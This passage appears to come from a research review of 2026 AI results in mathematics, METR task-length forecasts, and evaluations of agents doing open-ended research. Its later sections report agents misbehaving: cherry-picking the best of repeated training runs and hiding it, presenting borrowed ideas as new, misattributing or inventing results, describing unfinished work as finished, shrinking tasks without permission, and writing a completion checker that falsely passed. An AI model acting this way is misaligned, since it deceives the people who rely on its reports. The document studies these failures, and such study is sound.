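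The choice of a smooth force is weak evidence of copying, because OpenAI had assigned all four official versions of the problem, and two of them include such a force. OpenAI's agents also solved the Euler problem with no outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet done. Even if OpenAI copied nothing, the rumour was useful because it suggested that problems of this kind might be within reach, which is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on one. The agents could also read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in a stored copy of the internet. So even on OpenAI's account, we can't credit the whole discovery to 88 hours of machine reasoning.

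Buckmaster and Alpöge later proved that singularities can form with no outside force in the Navier–Stokes equations and, with Matei Coiculescu, in the Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the paths experts expected, which is to build an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. The broad strategy was therefore already known, and the AI-assisted work was to carry it out.

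### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, November 20, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, made with an internal Anthropic model. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, puts the prose version at more than 250,000 pages, too long for anyone to have read before judging it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Experts had already vetted the wording of that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof.

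Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, covers about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. It begins with an idea in a result that OpenAI had just published. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for function fields, where the problem is easier. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on zeros that count several times over, which are hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified problem, and guided Claude to a real setting that resembled it. They then imitated the repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts. To study the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, a length that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

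Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a mind returning to a problem. The work lasted for weeks, joined ideas from different places, and used a clue that OpenAI had published for other reasons. But Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since his student days, so any incubation may have happened in his head and not in the model. His account doesn't say how many agents or tokens were used, or compare this approach with other ways of working. The number theorist Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, could not tell how much of Alpöge's success was due to skill with AI systems and how much to better models and more computation, but thought it was "surely some of both".

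### What happens with less guidance?

These are all successes, and like Poincaré's recollections they leave out most of the failed attempts. OpenAI's October 6 release is more informative about failures. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch (October 2026) counted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, in 722 manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

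This shows that a model can often make progress on open problems without a mathematician steering it. But we can infer little about deliberation from the use of a single prompt, since a model can work for minutes or days after receiving one. The 9% includes partial progress, and fewer than half of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check.

Google DeepMind's result on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of objects in number theory, involved more human guidance. According to Radar Digital (December 2026), a team of agents proved one case under the direction of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

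The cases compare as follows, with dashes for missing figures:

| Result (2026) | Agents | Time | What people contributed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on zeta zeros | About 60 in the second session | A day and a half in the second session | The problem, encouragement and choices between options | AI referees, mathematicians, Lean |
| Euler, smooth force | – | About a year | An existing method and constant guidance | Lean |
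| Navier–Stokes, smooth force | About 10,000 | 88 hours | Versions of the problem, and insights passed between groups | Lean |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | – | – | Mostly one prompt per problem | Lean for about 45% of papers |
| Riemann hypothesis | – | About six weeks | The starting ideas and early direction | Lean |
| Cohen–Lenstra, one case | A team | – | Guidance from a mathematician | Computer check of the main theorems |

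These results vary enormously in how much human guidance they involved and how long they took, but nearly all of them used a strong model and a proof checker. Long incubation is therefore unlikely to be necessary for discovery in mathematics, though it could still make discoveries more frequent or possible with fewer resources.

### A case that needed a laboratory

Few other fields have an automatic checker like Lean. In November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes general-purpose models that designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Each protein was meant to bind to a chosen target molecule. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs succeeded.

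Here the verifier was an experiment, so the result is a useful sign that AI discovery is not limited to proofs. But specialized biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, and people had set a clear goal for the search. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug or a useful tool. The tests show that some designs worked, but not whether this was due to longer reasoning or just more candidates.

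### Is a proof the same as a discovery?

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. They believe AI companies harm mathematics by treating its famous problems as benchmarks.

Tao (2026) gave a concrete version of this argument a few days before OpenAI's announcement. The Navier–Stokes problem matters little for weather forecasts or other practical uses, because engineers already know how well their simulations work. Much of its value lay in the new methods people would develop while trying to solve it. Tao argued that if a mostly AI-generated solution came first, it could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

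This loss isn't inevitable. Anthropic's mathematicians condensed Claude's August proof into a short note for experts, and Alpöge expects much simpler versions of the Riemann proof. Persiflage, who also tells students that understanding is the goal, looks forward to learning how that proof works. But the objection limits what these results show about research ability. In most of them, people had chosen the question long before, and Lean could check the answer. An open-ended researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking and recognise an important idea before anyone can prove it. Claude's August result comes closer to that than the more famous proofs, because Claude failed at its assigned problem but noticed that something else it had found was worth keeping.

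## How well do trends in task length forecast research ability?

Many forecasters use the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, because they need something they can measure repeatedly. They can't judge how quickly AI systems are getting better at research from a list of discoveries, since famous problems differ too much and few people report failures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known series of task-length measurements. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the forecast depends on how closely research resembles software work.

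### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

1. Staff assemble tasks that have full instructions and a program to score the result. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
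2. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
3. An agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. It reads off the lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

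If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The number α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter.

In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that β is about 0.57 and that the model has a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The curve averages over very different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

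A time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI deliberates. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could split them. For the same reason, the hundreds of thousands of agent-hours that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem don't amount to a time horizon of that length. Extended deliberation can lengthen a horizon only by helping the agent complete harder tasks.

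### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

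The choice of tasks accounts for some of that speed-up. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper for the same models.

By early 2026 the new set was also nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

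*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is five doublings, or one every four months. This is close to METR's figure, but it compares just two measurements on different tasks.

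### How much depends on the human times?

METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for the small number of human attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

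Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. People who fail would probably have needed longer than those who succeed, so averaging only the successes underestimates how long the tasks take. The doubling time hardly changes because an error that affects all tasks by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If METR did, the people who did the easier tasks would have taken longer on the harder ones than the recorded times, and horizons have been growing faster than METR's estimates suggest.

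The choice of statistical model also matters more when a test has few tasks that the best AI models fail. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

### Extrapolating to a month and a year

The table starts from a task length of 27 hours in November 2026. A full-time working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long. Reaching it takes 2.63 doublings, or 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the starting length, which takes 6.21 doublings, or about 22 months. The table also uses two of the slower doubling times from Time Horizon 1.1.

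| Doubling time | Models behind the trend | 50% horizon reaches a working month | 50% horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 estimate | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | Since 2023 | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| 6.4 months (196 days) | Since 2019 | April 2028 | March 2030 |

The forecast dates depend less on the starting point than on the doubling time. If the 27-hour starting point is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates move by 1.2 doubling times, or a little over four months. Requiring 80% success would delay the dates by about nine months if current models' curves are as steep as GPT-5's.

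Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to choose the right doubling time, even one year ahead. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, that looked much too conservative, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours was much closer to the first guess. The comparison is inexact because the new tasks differ from those Cotra had in mind, but it suggests that the February jump was a poor guide to the rest of the year.

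### What the extrapolation assumes

The calculation requires human time to remain a good guide to difficulty far beyond the tasks that METR has. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve f, so that difficulty could rise at different speeds:

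ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Difficulty barely rose as task length went from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose almost in a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore meant a much smaller rise in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length. The flexible curve also predicted success better on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they point out that another flat or unusually steep stretch could lie beyond 30 hours, about the length of the longest tasks they had.

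Very long tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. Cotra observes that a month of software work usually divides into pieces that several people can do in parallel, while an hour of debugging doesn't. If all long projects could be divided into shorter tasks, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. The extrapolation would then predict this ability too late. Cotra doubts that this approach will fully work, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

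Cotra's example of a task that may really last a year is a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture before a breakthrough. People report incubation in this kind of work, and none of METR's tasks are that long. We can't tell from a trend based on software whether agents would make progress on such a problem by the time their horizon reached 2,000 hours, or might do so much earlier.

The most doubtful assumption is that the trend carries over to work without quick feedback. The AI research group Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still did worse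 on METR's tests of judgment than on coding, and that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans can also be a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relationship between the two in video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR found exponential trends in time horizons in several other domains, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

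### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has data on real research tasks because its researchers now delegate much of their work to agents. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

The company updated its figures in a second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so better choices of task may explain part of the improvement.

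METR's curve makes the two sets of results easier to compare. If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve through OpenAI's October figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times as long. Several differences between the tests could account for the gap:

- METR's tasks are self-contained and come with complete instructions. A researcher's request often depends on earlier conversations, unfamiliar code and unstated preferences.
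- METR times people who are new to a project, and it believes they take longer than experts who know the work. If an insider needs nine hours for a task that takes a newcomer 27, the same task counts as three times as long at METR.
- A program scores METR's tasks, and agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole.
- OpenAI's figures count only unassisted success. In its September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.
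- METR's headline figure is for the best public model, while researchers may use several models, including cheaper ones.

Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex programming tasks for running trained models (inference). An agent can therefore be very useful for monitoring an experiment overnight but unable to build the software the experiment runs on.

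### Naam's critique

The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap undermines the forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the calculated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to score them, and that real work is much messier. METR accepts this limitation.

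Naam also argues that the gap is growing. By the same calculation, the best model available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

The 133-fold gap reflects the calculated horizon more than METR's measurements. The 26.7 hours was calculated from other benchmarks for 80% success, while METR's similar figure of 27 hours in November was for 50% success. If current models' curves are as steep as GPT-5's, METR's figure corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five hours. The gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes is then about 25-fold, which is still very large.

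Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may also be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. Impossible tasks affect a model's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Suppose a model has GPT-5's horizons on possible tasks (137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%), but 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it needs to complete 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon then falls from 25 minutes to less than five, while its 50% horizon falls only from 137 minutes to about 88. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

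Progress can also look fast or slow depending on the success rate chosen. A curve through OpenAI's March figures crosses 50% at about 50 minutes, compared with 2.2 hours in October, so the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. If the curve had the same slope in both months, the doubling time was about three and a half months, similar to METR's. But when each month has its own curve, the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any progress. These estimates are very rough because they use only four numbers and extend the curves well below two hours. They suggest that Naam is right about reliability, but that this doesn't show agents are improving slowly on long tasks.

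Another reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam answers that Anthropic has not published comparably detailed data, and that it had METR redact the most compelling evidence from an assessment of its research. So outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's agents do much better on everyday work.

The forecast depends most on whether performance on real work trails the benchmark by a constant factor or improves more slowly. A constant 12-fold gap would delay the dates in the table by only about 13 months, at 3.6 months per doubling. If we extrapolate from OpenAI's own figures at the two doubling times above, unassisted agents would reach a 50% chance of success on a month of real work between mid-2028 and spring 2029, and on a year of it between mid-2029 and late 2030. Both would happen much later if performance on real work doubles more slowly than that.

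### Forecasts with dates

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, several months before METR's trend reaches tasks that take a working year. A system could meet the first goal while succeeding unaided on only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, because an intern can ask for help. The second goal presumably requires much more independence, although OpenAI expects its automated researcher to work under human supervision too.

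The AI Futures Project's best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems fully automate coding in early 2027 and take over AI research later that year. It assumed that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. In Naam's comparison, its 80% horizons were more than 110 times those inside OpenAI and Google. This part of the scenario now looks too fast for everyday research work, although the scenario describes one possible path and is not a median forecast.

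Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two predictions that such scenarios combine: that AI will soon do all AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Davidson thought full automation was considerably closer than before, but was less confident than the AI Futures Project about continued acceleration. Better models provide more research labour, but experiments also need computing power, and a shortage of it could later limit progress. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

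The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) expected it in 2047.

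These dates don't directly contradict a forecast of automated AI research in 2028. A system could do all the work of an AI laboratory and still be worse than a good lawyer or therapist, and the panel's milestone covers every occupation. But it's hard to explain a gap of about twenty years this way, because automated researchers would presumably speed up the automation of the remaining occupations. Most of the panel must therefore expect automated research to come later than 2028, or expect it to speed up the automation of other work much less than the AI Futures Project expects.

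The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before AI systems settled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, the latter many years earlier than Metaculus had forecast. That early result is a good reason to distrust late dates for problems with checkable answers, but it is weaker evidence about occupations where the work is harder to check.

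## Can today's agents do research that has no known answer?

METR scores most of its tasks with a program, so its time horizons are only indirect evidence about open-ended research, where nobody knows the answer and the researcher has to choose what to try and judge what counts as progress. Four evaluations from the second half of 2026 tested agents on this kind of research more directly. The agents handled most of the engineering, but experts accepted almost none of the resulting research. How much this proves depends on the grading, which is the hardest part of such a test to get right.

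### Why open-ended research is hard to grade

A proof checker can confirm a theorem that nobody has proved before, but no such tool exists for a new explanation of how a plasma behaves. Most benchmarks avoid having to judge open-ended results by setting a fixed target, such as training a small model as quickly as possible, and letting a program measure the result. This means a person has already decided what counts as progress, and making that decision is a large part of research.

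Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that this is a weak test because reviewers are inconsistent. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have reversed about half of the acceptances. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. A developer who submits twenty weak papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

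A language model can review papers more cheaply than people can, but it may approve a well-written paper whose experiments were never run. Experts who know the question well can instead compare an agent's work with an answer that people have already found, or write down in advance what a good answer would need to include.

### Questions that people had already answered

In what Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then review its work as they would a conference submission. They tested two questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has shifted away from the expected data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented graphics processors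 (GPUs) and access to the open web.

The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Engineering did not hold the agents back. With almost no help, they reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction after that, although it had more than 100 hours left. Its paper argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

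Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, and the team disclosed that some of its core members doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same criticisms as the reviewers. A stronger objection is that the agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Two questions are also a very small sample. A rerun of the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex failed in much the same way, though that agent found a dataset with a real shift.

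*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares agents' research with human work numerically. In its evaluation, InnovationEval, agents had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Their techniques were measured against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen SDPO, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

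On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from steps outside the task's scope. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. They traced most of Sol's method to earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

A score of 15% doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. SDPO was chosen as a success from a field where many projects fail, and nobody has measured how often a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours finds anything as good. The evaluation is also based on only one method so far, and it is less open-ended than the shadow evaluations because the agents knew which scores they had to raise.

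Prior knowledge is a problem for any test with a hidden answer, because the answer eventually becomes public. By the time Owen and Bye finished, two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on part of SDPO, and it searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. The agents therefore had trouble both finding an idea and making it work.

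### Fifteen questions that nobody had answered

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used research problems with no known answer. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, drew on their own papers to propose 15 follow-up studies that they believed nobody had published. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another was to replace a hand-designed description of an atom's surroundings with one that a computer learns. About half of the studies were exploratory, with no single number to improve.

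Nine agents each attempted all 15 directions, for a total of 135 submissions. Each agent started with the original paper, its code and its data, and could search the internet. Six of the directions came with eight H200 GPUs. There was no time limit, and the average submission took about 14 hours.

In early trials, agents often stopped before they had finished, so the team added a relaunch loop. When an agent ended its session, the scaffold restarted it in the same workspace and had it assess what was there. The loop stopped when the agent judged its work complete, or after five rounds.

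A submission had to meet three conditions:

1. Integrity: the paper's claims match the code and the logs, with nothing invented.
2. Completeness: the paper comes with all the files and records that the task requires.
3. Sufficiency: the work meets the standard the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

Claude Opus 5 turned each scientist's proposal into a detailed list of requirements, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The agents could read the requirements before they began. GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times, and a requirement counted as met only if it passed at least three times.

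No submission met all three conditions. Of the 135, 114 failed on integrity, and only one was both honest and complete.

| Agent | Submissions that passed on integrity (of 15) | Integrity items met | Research items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
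| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

The "research items" in the table cover both completeness and sufficiency. A submission fails if it misses a single item, so the headline result of zero passes is less informative than it looks. If an agent met 84% of items and its misses were independent, it would satisfy a 20-item list only about 3% of the time and would probably not pass once in 15 attempts. Under a looser rule that required 90% of the items for a condition, 12 of the 135 submissions met the scientist's standard.

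The most common failure, in 128 submissions, was inadequate files or records, such as a missing plan that the agent should have written before its experiments. Many scientists would fail on that too. It is harder to excuse the 120 submissions that departed from the required method, the 104 with inadequate analysis, and the 83 that missed a scientific target.

There is also no human score for comparison, because nobody had pursued these directions before. Nobody knows whether a good scientist could meet every requirement, and some of the hoped-for results may not exist. An agent that honestly reported that its method was worse than the old one could miss its target without having done anything wrong.

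### Can we trust the AI judge?

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top-scoring agent, so it might have favoured its own work. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026) had another company's model regrade 30 submissions for integrity. That model ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which counts against favouritism, but it passed twice as many submissions as GPT-6 Astra had. The broad ranking therefore seems more reliable than the count of 114.

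The judge's verdicts weren't always consistent either. In a check on 52 submissions, Lee and colleagues found that Astra's four verdicts on integrity were unanimous for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

They also asked the original papers' authors to criticise three AI-written follow-ups each, without saying which agent had produced them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the experts' criticisms about whether a submission had achieved its goal. The requirements covered 55 of the 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the judge agreed with 35 of those, or about half of the 73. One expert complained that a paper described earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The judge had rated the paper's comparisons with earlier work highly.

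This comparison shows that the judge can recognise faults that experts see, but not that it would recognise an excellent paper, because the comparison included none. Kirgis and colleagues had the same difficulty with their AI reviewers, since a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate on two bad papers.

### Results from the wrong experiment

*Into the Unknown* reports many integrity failures but few cases of outright faking. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two submissions contained results typed into the code and presented as computed.

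To find the source of the bad numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked by hand whether the agent's files supported 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report an accuracy it had obtained with a different model.

A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around a number with the labels on the possible sources. Of the 85 claims it certified, people judged 78 to be traceable, so it can save a person some checking. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were sound, so a claim it fails to certify isn't necessarily wrong. The study covers only numbers, and its findings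 are no excuse for the 68 papers that described unfinished work as finished.

In InnovationEval, both agents reported scores that were real and correctly labelled but misleading, because they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. According to Owen and Bye, both agents recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new.

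Agents don't always report their results dishonestly. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs from their runs and found no significant attempt to game the evaluation. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. The instruction to double-check may have helped, but the tasks, models and scaffolds differed from those in the other evaluations, so we can't isolate its effect.

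### Can agents judge ideas?

METR tested judgment more closely in November. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Scoring arguments is similar to what the critic does in Gwern's daydreaming loop, so being bad at it would also limit background recombination. But philosophical arguments are an imperfect stand-in for scientific ideas, because people disagree about which arguments are good and no experiment can settle the disagreement.

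The result on designing evaluations also needs some care, because METR's own staff graded the designs and could have failed one for not suiting METR's needs. Models are also improving at this task. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably, METR still might not use a design that reaches that level. METR now also uses tests of this kind in its work with developers. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using a benchmark of conceptual arguments and Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

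### Would more time help?

To see why agents fell short in *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of trying another approach. In 21, it shrank the task without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

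One run by Fable 5 shows how a small error can go unnoticed through many checks. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch program. The checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Later reviews relied on the checker. More time would not have exposed the error unless the agent had gone back to its original plan.

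In these evaluations, agents rarely ran out of time. The two Opus 4.8 agents spent well under half of their $3,000, even though Kirgis and colleagues encouraged them to use it. When both finished early with papers that their own reviewer rejected, the team gave them another 24 hours. One agent used part of this for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed, and the reviewer still didn't accept either paper. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen method at a larger scale or to write the paper.

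The relaunch loop had a similar weakness, because the agent that had stopped too early also decided whether the work was complete. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro's median run lasted 19.5 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's lasted only 2.9, yet its papers were much better, which mostly reflects the difference between the models. Among papers by the same agent, run length had no clear link with the share of research items met. Somers' D, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no association, averaged −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.14. Harder problems probably take longer, which could hide a benefit from extra time.

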